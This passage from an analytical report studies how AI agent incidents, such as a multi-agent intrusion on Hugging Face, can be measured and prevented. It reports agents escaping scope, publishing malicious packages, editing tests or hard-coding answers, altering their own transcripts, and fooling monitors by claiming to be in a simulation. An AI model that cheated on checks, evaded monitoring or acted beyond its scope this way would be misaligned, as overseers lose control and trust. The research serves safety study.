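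The design works only if investigators choose the harmless runs without regard to whether they passed the stage. If they pick the most interesting ones, and half of these passed it, the odds ratio falls to 9. Undetected harm can instead make the odds ratio too high. A company that looks for harm only in runs that passed the stage will miss the harmful runs that skipped it. If there were six such runs among the 980 counted as harmless, the true odds ratio would be about 20.

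Harmful and harmless runs also have to match in running time. In Anthropic's four cases, the agents worked for 10 to 34 hours. A harmless run that finished in 20 minutes had far less opportunity to pass any stage, so comparing it with those cases would make almost every event look like a warning sign. The investigator can compare each harmful run with harmless ones that were still going after the same amount of time.

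The records of the Hugging Face intrusion allow only part of this comparison, because Wijk and colleagues analysed only the agents that used the message board. Comparing the roughly 700 attackers with the roughly 500 other users could show what distinguished the agents that joined the attack, but not why some agents found the board and most did not.

### Runs that can end in several ways

An odds ratio treats a run as either harmful or harmless, and ignores how long it lasted and how else it might have ended. Bouke adds both in what he calls a competing-hazards model. A run consists of a series of attempts, up to a budget of K attempts. At each attempt, one of the following happens:

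| Event | Symbol for its probability | Does the run end? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task within its permitted scope | s | Yes |
| The agent stops safely | g | Yes |
| An out-of-scope action takes effect (scope escape) | e | Yes |
| A monitor terminates the run | d | Yes |
| The environment blocks an out-of-scope attempt | a × (1 − b) | No |
| The agent simply continues | the remainder | No |

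Each of the first four probabilities is a hazard, the probability that an event happens at a given attempt if the run has lasted until then. The hazards compete because a run that stops safely at its third attempt can no longer escape at its tenth. A run that uses up its budget is censored.

As before, the escape hazard e is a × b, where a is the agent's chance of trying an out-of-scope action and b is the environment's chance of letting it through. The model records only the first ending of each run, so it counts an escape as the end even if the agent keeps acting. Tracking an agent that breaks into a system and then withdraws would require another state.

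Let h be the sum of s, g, e and d. The probability that a run has escaped by attempt K is then

F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + … , up to the K-th term.

Each term multiplies the escape hazard at one attempt by the probability that the run has survived all the earlier ones. If the hazards are the same at every attempt, the sum simplifies to

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of completing its task at each attempt and a 3 per cent chance of stopping safely. It tries something out of scope on 10 per cent of attempts, and 20 per cent of those actions succeed, so e is 2 per cent. There is no monitor, so h is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 per cent. The first attempt therefore has a 2 per cent chance of ending in an escape. Only 90 per cent of runs reach the second attempt, which adds 1.8 per cent, and the third adds 1.62 per cent. After ten attempts, 13.0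 per cent of runs have escaped, 32.6 per cent have completed the task, 19.5 per cent have stopped safely, and 34.9 per cent have run out of attempts.

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Change | Escapes within ten attempts | Escapes with no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Halve a, or halve b | 6.8% | 11.1% |
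| Double the chance of a safe stop | 11.6% | 15.4% |
| Make the task impossible (s = 0) | 16.1% | 40.0% |
| Make the task impossible and remove safe stops | 18.3% | 100% |

An impossible task barely changes the risk in a short run but doubles it in a long one. Even in a long run, escape becomes certain only if the agent never stops and nobody stops it. A developer who tests agents on short tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that impossible tasks and missing exits are harmless for agents that work for days.

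How quickly runs end also matters. In Bouke's example, completion and escape are equally likely at each attempt and nothing else can end the run. If each has a hazard of 1 per cent, about 9 per cent of runs escape within ten attempts, compared with about 45 per cent if each has a hazard of 10 per cent. The ratio of the two hazards is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot judge the risk from that ratio alone.

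Someone who can tolerate an escape probability of ε can use the same formula to find the largest acceptable budget:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

In the example, a tolerance of 5 per cent allows two attempts, and a tolerance of 10 per cent allows six. A tolerance of 20 per cent or more sets no limit, because the escape probability never rises above 20 per cent. This calculation assumes constant hazards, but an agent that knows it has two attempts left may behave differently from one with two hundred, so an estimate made under one limit may not hold under another.

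### Giving each stage its own exit rates

A stage-based account adds the claim that these hazards depend on the stage the run has reached. To test it, an investigator counts the attempts that runs spent in each stage and the exits of each kind. Suppose that 100 runs produce these totals:

| Stage | Attempts | Completed | Met a block | Stopped safely | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted route open | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
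| Permitted route blocked | 200 | 8 | – | 8 | 4 |

Agents escaped in none of the 1,000 attempts they made while the route was open and in 2 per cent of the attempts they made after a block. These figures support the risk claim. If agents had also escaped 20 times while the route was open, the rate would have been 2 per cent in both stages, and the block would not have predicted escape.

The table also shows where an intervention might help. If agents in the second stage stopped safely twice as often, about 3 of the 20 blocked runs would escape instead of 4. Halving the number of runs that met a block would reduce the escapes to 2, provided the remaining blocked runs escaped at the same rate as before.

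Counts can easily include loops, in which agents are blocked repeatedly. The Hugging Face agents lost one substitute route after another, so an investigator could record separate escape rates for the first, second and third blocks. Comparing these rates would show whether later blocks are more dangerous than the first.

Estimating these rates takes more than a list of outcomes. Bouke sets three conditions:

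- The evaluator must define an attempt in advance, for example as one use of a tool, and apply that definition throughout.
- The limit on attempts must not depend on how the run is going. If an evaluator stops the runs that look dangerous and treats them as censored, the remaining runs will be the better-behaved ones and the estimated escape hazard will be too low. Such stops belong under d. AISI terminated all its runs when it discovered the incident, so any that were still in progress raise this problem.
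- The record must show blocked attempts as well as successful ones, or the environment's response must be known by design. If 8 per cent of attempts are blocked out-of-scope actions and 2 per cent are successful ones, then a is 10 per cent and b is 20 per cent.

### What published tests and reports record

Bouke checked whether published work meets these conditions. He examined 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents that act over several steps, published between January 2025 and September 2026.

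| What the evaluation does | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Records out-of-scope effects or breaches of the task's specification | 87 | – |
| Records safe stops as a separate outcome | 26 | 11 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
| Distinguishes an exhausted budget from failure | 10 | 10 |
| Releases step-by-step records of runs | 20 | 6 |
| Meets every condition for estimating the hazards | 0 | – |

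Most of the 102 evaluations record the harmful ending, but only 20 record both it and the safe stop as separate outcomes. Studies of boundaries seldom measure stopping. FeasiGen is one of many studies that measure stopping but include no boundary. It gave nine models 1,036 impossible tasks and found that they wrongly continued in between 23.5 and 73.9 per cent of cases. This measures how often the models failed to stop within the budget, but not what they would have done in the remaining cases if an illegitimate route had been available.

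Another test used strict access rules and recorded a blocked action in 33 per cent of 2,051 trials. After being blocked, some agents carried on until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. Counting these two endings together would hide a large difference in what might happen in a longer run.

The evaluations also measure effort in 17 different units, from one tool call to a minute of elapsed time. An escape hazard of 1 per cent per minute may be a very different risk from one of 1 per cent per tool call. For 90 evaluations, Bouke could not determine whether the agent had information about its budget.

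Twenty-six evaluations release at least some step-by-step records. Researchers could estimate the escape hazard from 11 of them, the separate values of a and b from nine, and the safe-stop hazard from three. The study of reasoning effort described earlier comes closest to a complete record. It records each turn and each blocked call and separates exhausted budgets from failures, but it has no category for stopping.

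Some of these counts are uncertain. Bouke recorded a distinction as absent if a paper did not mention it, so some evaluators may have kept better records than they published. He had 50 evaluations coded a third time from the original papers. The final answer matched both earlier passes in only 231 of 550 decisions, just one of them in 262, and neither in 57. The other 52 evaluations were coded only once. If every partial or undetermined answer were resolved in the evaluators' favour, the number of evaluations that record safe stops separately would rise from 26 to 38, and still none would meet every condition.

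The 22 incident reports support fewer conclusions. In 20 of them, the environment let an out-of-scope action take effect, and 19 involved an open route to the internet. Bouke takes this as a sign that persistent agents and permissive environments often combine to cause harm. That is plausible, but an investigator cannot estimate b from reports that do not count blocked attempts. The sample also includes 12 incidents from evaluations and only one from ordinary deployment.

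The role of impossible tasks is also unclear from the reports. Six describe tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope, and nine do not say whether it could have. The share of impossible tasks could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to about two thirds. Even an exact share would have to be compared with the share among runs that ended without incident to show whether impossible tasks make harm more likely.

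### Solved and never-solved tasks

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion contains enough information for one such comparison. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke derives a ratio from the two figures as follows:

1. Let D be the number of tasks that agents discussed on the board.
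2. Of the 198 never-solved tasks, agents discussed 0.93 × D, a share of 0.93D / 198.
3. Of the 700 tasks that a model had solved at least once, agents discussed 0.07 × D, a share of 0.07D / 700.
4. Dividing the first share by the second cancels D and leaves (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed on the board. This ratio can be calculated without D because it compares the discussed tasks with a complete list of tasks, much as a case-control study compares cases with the population they came from. Rounding in the 93 per cent alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

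The same figures also limit the share of solved tasks that agents could have discussed. Agents cannot have discussed more than 198 never-solved tasks, so D was at most about 212. They therefore discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, or 2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks, and that the 93 per cent is a share of tasks, not messages. It also does not account for how long agents worked on each task. An agent that solves its task stops looking for help, while one with an impossible task may continue for days and have many more chances to find the board. If agents made ten times as many attempts on never-solved tasks, the ratio per attempt would be only about 5. Bouke therefore calls 47 a ratio of incidences, not hazards.

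The never-solved tasks are not quite the same as the impossible ones. ExploitGym's creators estimate that at least 269 of the tasks are impossible. If they are right, models produced correct answers for 70 or more impossible tasks, presumably by some other route, so the solved group includes both possible and impossible tasks. The outcome counted is also only a mention on the board, so it does not follow that an agent with a never-solved task was 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face. Agents with other tasks could also join the attack once they had found the board.

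The ratio is still strong evidence that blocked tasks and out-of-scope cooperation tended to occur together in this test. Only an extreme difference in working time could explain the whole ratio, and the block would have caused part of that difference.

Working time does seem to have mattered. OpenAI ran the agents at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model can write while working on a problem. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing that almost no agents used the board at the three lowest of the seven settings, and about 7 per cent did at the highest. Longer runs contain more attempts, so they would produce such a rise even if the chance of using the board at each attempt stayed the same. The chart doesn't give the number of attempts, so it cannot show whether that chance also rose.

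### Agents that share information, hidden events and private logs

If N agents do not affect one another and each has a probability F of escaping within its budget, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With F at 0.1 per cent and 1,000 agents, this is 63 per cent. If the agents depend on one another in an unknown way, the probability could be anywhere between 0.1 per cent and 100 per cent.

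Bouke proposes, only as a starting hypothesis to test, that agents that share their findings can be treated as one agent with a larger budget, so that ten agents with 100 attempts each would count as one with 1,000. The hypothesis may fail because sharing can change the hazards. On the July message board, an agent that found tools others had built could succeed where it would have failed alone. Of 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues drew at random, nine showed an agent that had received work that came from one main coordinator.

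Dependence also reduces the evidence a large incident provides. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size. If the pairwise correlation in the 700 attackers' behaviour were 0.5, they would provide about as much information about agents in general as two independent agents. An analyst should therefore group runs that shared a channel and treat each group as one unit when calculating an estimate's precision.

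Concealment creates two problems. If a monitor terminates dangerous runs, an agent that hides its actions is less likely to be terminated and so more likely to escape. If a monitor only records, hiding actions leaves the risk unchanged but distorts the estimates. In the earlier example, agents made blocked attempts 8 per cent of the time and successful ones 2 per cent. If half the blocked attempts went unrecorded, the investigator would calculate a as 6 per cent and b as 33 per cent. This would make the agent look more cautious and the environment weaker than they are.

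Some actions may be hidden in the Hugging Face records. Many agents tried to find ways to alter their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read.

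Companies keep most of the logs needed for these counts private. OpenAI withheld some figures about the length of the July transcripts as commercially sensitive, so readers of the investigation cannot calculate a rate per attempt. AISI's summary gives the number of runs by model but not how many of the other 112 runs completed the task, stopped safely or ran out of budget.

Full transcripts can contain trade secrets or details that would help someone repeat an attack. But an analyst could estimate the hazards from a table with one row per attempt. Each row would give the type of event, whether an out-of-scope action took effect, and whether the agent tried to stop. Where a developer cannot release even that, Bouke asks for at least the number of events of each type at the first attempt, the second, and so on.

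## Experiments that add or remove one condition

Even a complete table of attempts cannot show whether a blocked task makes an agent more likely to go out of scope. A developer may give its hardest tasks to its most persistent model, and the persistence could then explain both the blocks and the out-of-scope actions. An experimenter can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide which runs get the block. Persistent agents then land in both groups equally often on average, and the same holds for every other difference between runs, including those nobody has thought of. A large gap in harm between the groups must then come from the block.

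AI agents are easier to experiment on than people because a researcher can start the same model any number of times with exactly the same instructions. The output still varies because a model normally chooses its words partly at random, so researchers repeat each condition and compare how often a behavior occurs. They often run every model on every task under every condition the same number of times, rather than assigning conditions at random. This also works because nothing about a run can influence which condition it gets.

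Researchers can add or remove a condition at the start of a run or partway through. In the first case, they compare new runs with and without the condition, which measures its effect on the whole run. In the second, they take the record of an earlier run, cut it at a chosen step, edit one thing, and let the model continue from there many times. This measures the edit's effect from that step onwards, but not how likely the agent was to reach the step.

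### Rules that disappear from an agent's record

An agent on a long task produces more text than its model can take in at once, so the software around the model replaces the record with a summary from time to time. The summary usually covers what the agent has done and what remains, but it can easily omit what the agent must not do. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) test the effect of such omissions in *The Missing Boundary*.

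Their agents had ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces, such as sorting a mailbox or buying from a supplier, with no attacker and no conflicting goal. Every task had a safe ending, even if that meant reporting a problem and waiting. Ying and colleagues switched three conditions on or off:

- Goal pressure added urgency to the instructions, such as an approaching release deadline.
- Weakened constraints meant that, after a fixed point, a summary without the prohibitions replaced the record.
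- Unsafe opportunity meant that, after the permitted steps, a tool appeared with which the agent could do what the operator had forbidden.

In one task, the operator asked for a plan to return a failed online service to an earlier version, and told the agent not to carry it out. If a trial failed, the agent had to report this and wait for the person in charge. The trial failed, and a tool for changing the live service became available. One model used the tool immediately when the summary omitted the prohibition, but asked the person in charge for permission when the summary kept it.

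Ying and colleagues counted a run as a loss of control only if an out-of-scope action changed something in the simulated environment, so blocked attempts did not count. They ran five models on six kinds of task under all eight combinations of conditions, five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs. Each cell below covers 300 runs, half of them with goal pressure.

| Constraints | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
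|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0% | 9.33% |
| Weakened | 0% | 55% |

We can learn little about the agents from the zeros, because no agent can complete an action that is unavailable in its environment. The useful comparison is in the right-hand column, where weakening the constraints multiplied the rate by about six.

Goal pressure mattered much less. Across all 1,200 runs, it raised the rate from 14.5 to 17.7 per cent, but this understates its effect because half of the runs offered no unsafe action. When constraints were weakened and an unsafe action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent (from 74 to 91 of 150 runs). Even if the runs were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval for that increase would extend from about 0 to 23 percentage points, and one of the five models did slightly better under pressure. When constraints were intact, the totals imply that pressure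 raised the count only from 13 to 15 of 150 runs.

Ying and colleagues then moved to ten new kinds of task and applied all three conditions in every run. Of 250 runs, 155 (62 per cent) ended in a loss of control, with rates ranging from 30 to 92 per cent across models. They then repeated the 250 runs with the original instructions in view throughout and everything else unchanged, including the pressure and the unsafe tool, and none ended in a loss of control.

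Summaries caused a problem only when they omitted the rules. On four of the ten kinds of task, loss of control occurred in none of 100 runs with a summary that kept the rules, compared with 87 per cent of runs with a summary that omitted them. This suggests that developers can safely shorten an agent's record if they preserve the rules. The 87 per cent is higher than the 62 per cent only because these four tasks had the highest rates of the ten.

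A summary may also remove something that was encouraging misconduct. Anthropic reran the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, stopping at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. By the middle of the run, almost none of its answers acknowledged a possible effect. After the second summary, about 40 per cent did.

The results of Ying and colleagues support the risk claim and the prevention claim for a stage that Merton's sequence lacks, in which a rule drops out of the text an agent works from while the forbidden action is still possible. An observer can check for this stage by searching the summary for the rule. The results do not support a necessity claim, because 28 of the 193 harmful runs in the first study had the full instructions in view. Ying and colleagues nevertheless call the loss of constraints necessary for a loss of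 control in one of their case studies. The experiment does not test the order of the steps, because the software fixed it.

The results count most heavily against goal pressure, one of the conditions in Lemieux and Abouzeid's account. In these experiments, urgency added little to a risk that already existed and created almost none by itself. This weakens any account in which pressure drives an agent to cause harm, but only to a degree. The pressure was a sentence or two about deadlines, which may be much weaker than the persistence that OpenAI trained into its research model. Ying and colleagues also never compared a task the agent could finish with an otherwise identical one it could not, so the experiment did not test the effect of a blocked route.

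### What a teammate admits to

On the message board used in the Hugging Face intrusion, participation rose sharply after one agent showed that the attack worked. Researchers cannot tell from the records how much that agent's example mattered, because agents that read the board closely may have differed from the others. Criminologists face the same problem when they study the influence of delinquent friends, because people choose their own friends. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) avoided this problem by choosing each agent's peers themselves.

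The experiment used 420 teams, each with three agents of the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Every agent had a short programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, one task was to write a function that recognises leap years, and the faulty test counted 1900 as a leap year. The only ways to pass all five tests were to edit them or to write the wrong answer into the code. To add pressure, the instructions included a statement that three earlier attempts had failed and drawn criticism.

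Once every agent had run its tests, the scripted member posted one of two messages or stayed silent. In one message, it admitted writing the expected answer into its code and said that everyone did this. In the other, it said that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained why in its report. Each percentage below is based on 60 agents, except in the row for the two Claude models (120 agents) and the last row (420 agents).

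| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Both messages had the predicted effect. Compared with a silent teammate, a cheating teammate led to 14 more cheating agents out of 420, and an honest teammate led to 30 fewer. DeepSeek accounts for 12 of the 14-agent increase and 20 of the 30-agent decrease, so the overall result depends heavily on one model.

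The logs show why the teammate's example hardly affected other models. In 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, the agent had written the wrong answer into its code before it first ran the tests, and so before the teammate spoke. DeepSeek and Qwen agents usually tried an honest solution first. A teammate's example therefore had most effect after the agent discovered the faulty test and before it decided what to do. Dividing the run into stages is useful here because the same message has little effect once the agent has decided.

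About a fifth of the agents whose teammate posted a message never opened it. Ozer and colleagues were right to count them anyway, because comparing readers with non-readers would have brought back the selection problem. Most of the non-readers were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, all of which cheated, so reading a message would have appeared to protect against cheating, whatever it said.

Some agents also repeated the teammate's justification. Among those that cheated, 13.7 per cent called cheating normal practice after the cheating message, compared with 3.4 per cent when the teammate was silent, and some described it as a team norm. Ozer and colleagues caution that the judges who coded these claims agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52).

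They also told half of the teams that a human auditor would read the chat, expecting this to discourage agents from discussing their tasks, which the instructions forbade. Instead, the share that did so rose from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have treated the monitored chat as a place to report problems.

The experiment suggests that peer influence is a risk factor for some models, but it cannot explain the Hugging Face attack. One fixed message is a much weaker influence than a board with tens of thousands of entries, working tools and agents that assign jobs. The cheating message gave models an example and a method, and either might have caused its effect. The runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, provide no evidence about peer influence because it cheated every time and never read the message.

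### Giving the agent a way to stop

An agent with an impossible task may cheat partly because nothing else will end the run. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, so any solution that passed was a cheat. They also told agents in the prompt to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, but the software returned feedback on each failed submission and prompted for another, up to a limit of ten.

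On one set of realistic tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time and another OpenAI model, o3, 49 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase that asked for human intervention and ended the run at once, these rates fell to 9 and 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Allowing repeated submissions had raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent, which fits the idea that agents become more likely to cheat as honest attempts fail.

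These were 2025 models, and the size of the effect may depend on wording. On simpler tasks with the same kind of contradiction, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases with one prompt and in 1 per cent with the strictest, which told it to stop and not to shape its code to the tests. Anyone who adds an exit also has to describe it, so the description could cause part of the effect.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tried to separate the two. Eight more recent models worked on nine programming problems whose automatic checkers had known faults, such as rejecting valid answers. Some runs included a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, and some included a written policy against editing the tests or hard-coding expected answers. Each cell shows the share of 360 runs in which the agent cheated.

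| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The tool helped with or without the policy, but the policy alone helped more than the tool alone. With both, six of the eight models never cheated. The other two were Gemini models, one of which cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither. The agents solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither, so the drop in cheating did not come from agents giving up.

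The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the wording, as Gomez acknowledges. The tool's instructions described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", which is itself a kind of policy. Testing the tool with a neutral description would show how much the option to report contributes by itself.

Only two of the 154 runs in which an agent filed a report also involved cheating, but this does not mean that every report took the place of cheating. With the tool alone, agents filed 59 reports but cheated in only 31 fewer runs, so nearly half of the reports probably came from runs that would have been honest anyway. Those reports are still useful to an operator, since almost all of them named the real fault. Agents mentioned a fault in their reasoning or code comments in 44 per cent of all runs, but mentioned one in the submitted answer in only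 12 per cent.

Gomez's study also comes closest to testing the blocked route. On nine other problems, whose checkers worked, the cheating rate without any intervention was close to zero. This supports the claim that a block raises the risk, at least for cheating on programming tests. But because the problems were different, a stronger test would repair the nine faulty checkers and give the same models the same problems again.

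Anthropic reran one of its own break-ins, in which its research model lost its target and went looking for others, to test the effect of offering an exit. The instructions in the reruns gave the model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for a valid reason. When the rerun began where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the rerun began later, while the model was working out whether the internet it had reached was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. The exit worked better before the model had begun to look for a substitute, as a stage-based account would predict.

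### Signs that a target is real or off limits

In other reruns, Anthropic changed what the models could see about their targets. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and attacked it anyway. At the point where the model found the company's website, Anthropic inserted different evidence and recorded whether the model still acted against the site.

| Evidence added | Any action against the site | Of which attempts to change, break into or scan it |
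|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while proof that the company was real made almost none, since the model had already recognised that it was. For this model, seeing that it has no permission is therefore a good candidate for a protective stage, and recognising that the target is real is a poor one.

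The research model behaved differently. It ended its attack in 5.5 per cent of unedited reruns. It never did so when Anthropic replaced the company's real name with an invented one, and always did so when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the target was real. Text inserted into its reasoning can evidently steer this model, but that does not prove that the sentences it wrote itself had the same influence.

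Evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, realistic details such as genuine-looking certificates raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it continued with out-of-scope actions in about 45 per cent of reruns either way. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated route instead.

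A reminder of the task's scope also worked on Mythos 5, but its effect weakened as the model carried on. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the record, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. For an operator, this means a rule stated once at the start may lose its effect even if no summary deletes it.

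### Newer models and the safeguards customers get

Developers can also keep the situation fixed and change the model. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs. The rate was lower for the newer Claude Opus 5 (31 per cent) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33 per cent), but lower still for the older Opus 4.6 (21 per cent) and Opus 4.7 (22 per cent), so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than the start of a steady decline.

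The models ranked differently in a second simulation, where they could not finish programming and data tasks without crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Opus 4.6 tried to cross it in 56 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. A company that reported only one of the two simulations could therefore give quite different impressions of its progress, depending on which it chose.

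In a third simulation, Anthropic reproduced a simplified version of the Hugging Face intrusion, including an impossible task and a message board with instructions left by other agents. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. An impossible task, bad examples and an available route were therefore not enough on their own to produce the attack. Training also mattered, as the research on reward hacking would suggest, although Anthropic varied the training of only one model.

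OpenAI's comparison suggests something similar but is harder to interpret. Its models behaved better with the prompt and software that customers get, but the two changed together, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them helped, or whether either would help a model that is already well into an attack.

In its technical report, OpenAI also concludes that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident. Gomez notes that before the intrusion, OpenAI already had such monitoring on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved. Someone must also act on a detection for it to prevent harm, as the alert of 27 June showed.

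In Anthropic's comparable figures, detection can depend heavily on what a monitor reads. A monitor that read both the agent's reasoning and its actions flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. When it read only the actions, it flagged about 50 per cent. A different safeguard, which checks each action before it happens, would have refused 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise.

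### How far constructed scenarios can be trusted

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every run with a severely harmful action included a statement that something about the situation was fake. In about three quarters of these runs with Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted the systems as real but took the people on them for bots or actors. The environment was in fact a simulation, so the rates might overstate what the same models would do to real people. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, the rates would instead understate it.

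Suspicion does not bias a comparison if it is equally common in both groups. Many designs meet this requirement, but sometimes the condition itself arouses suspicion. In the experiment on missing rules, if an agent saw a ban on changing the live service and then received a tool for changing it, it might have suspected that the tool was bait. The restored rule could then have worked partly by revealing the test. Asking the agents what they suspected would not settle this, because such answers are unreliable.

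A better reply is to vary the suspicion itself, as Anthropic did when it edited the evidence. The research model responded to signs that the situation was real, while Mythos 5 mostly ignored them. The incidents also make the objection less reassuring, because an agent that misbehaves only when it believes it is being tested is still dangerous if it can be wrong about that. Mythos 5 said that it was in a simulation while it was publishing a real package.

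Researchers also tend to adjust a scenario until misconduct appears, or choose cases in which it does. Anthropic's simulations use an automated auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour, and the company warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Gomez tested 14 models and dropped the six that cheated in fewer than 8 per cent of baseline runs. Because this again selects on the outcome, the 23.6 per cent baseline is useless as an estimate of how often models in general cheat.

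Choosing models and situations in which misconduct occurs is defensible when testing whether an intervention works, because researchers can't measure a reduction if there is no misconduct to begin with. Drug trials similarly enrol people who have the disease. The result applies to models and situations like those selected, but may not apply to a model that rarely misbehaves, which has little room to improve and could get worse. *ImpossibleBench* is less open to this criticism, since Zhong and colleagues adjusted their prompts to minimise cheating and still found a good deal of it.

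Tests built from past failures may also miss the next one. Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of its incidents. The company says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, though it has one now. However, OpenAI reports that it built evaluations from failures it had observed in a long-running model, and that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. Sceptics should ask for this kind of evidence, but OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring in the same period, so the tests may explain only part of the improvement.

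Finally, changing a condition can prevent harm in an experiment even if that condition did not cause past harms. How much it contributed depends on how common it was in the real world, which may differ from how common the experimenter made it. Suppose the rates Ying and colleagues found, 55 per cent with weakened constraints and 9.33 per cent with intact ones, also held in ordinary use wherever an unsafe action was available. The next table shows how much harm an operator would prevent by keeping the rules in view.

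| Share of runs with weakened constraints | Overall rate of harm | Share of harm prevented by restoring them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.8% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 13.9% | 33% |
| 1 in 2 | 32.2% | 71% |

The experiment is the same in all three rows. Nobody has published how often summaries drop an agent's rules in ordinary use, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth. Missing rules are also a poor explanation for the Hugging Face intrusion, because some of those agents stated the limit correctly in their traces and then broke it.

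Rerunning an actual incident comes closer to testing its cause, but an investigator must still judge which omissions count as failures. Reruns of Opus 4.7's attack on a company show that a banner forbidding access would have prevented most of the model's actions against it, and that a statement of scope in the operator's instructions would also have helped. Few people would conclude that the missing banner caused the attack, since companies do not normally need one to keep their customers' data off limits. The missing statement of scope is a more reasonable candidate, because setting an exercise includes defining its limits.

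## Putting probabilities on stages and predicting new cases

Experiments measure how one condition affects one step, so finding the probability that a run will go all the way from its first step to harm requires combining several steps. The usual method is to give each step a probability and multiply them.

### A simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, applied this method to the Hugging Face intrusion. In their model, an external incident happens only if five events all occur. Each event's probability depends on inputs between 0 and 1, such as the agent's capability or the strength of the monitoring. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of controls, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time and counting the results.

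The percentages below come from putting the average value of every input into their equations.

| Event | Inputs | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Capability, reward pressure, task difficulty | 36% | 36% |
| Containment escape: it finds a path out of its assigned area | Capability, isolation | 53% | 35% |
| Usable access: the path yields credentials or the power to run code | Capability, control of credentials | 46% | 25% |
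| Persistence: it keeps the access long enough to continue | Capability, monitoring | 32% | 21% |
| Detection failure: nobody stops it before the external effect | Monitoring, authorisation | 75% | 33% |
| All five | | 2.1% | 0.2% |

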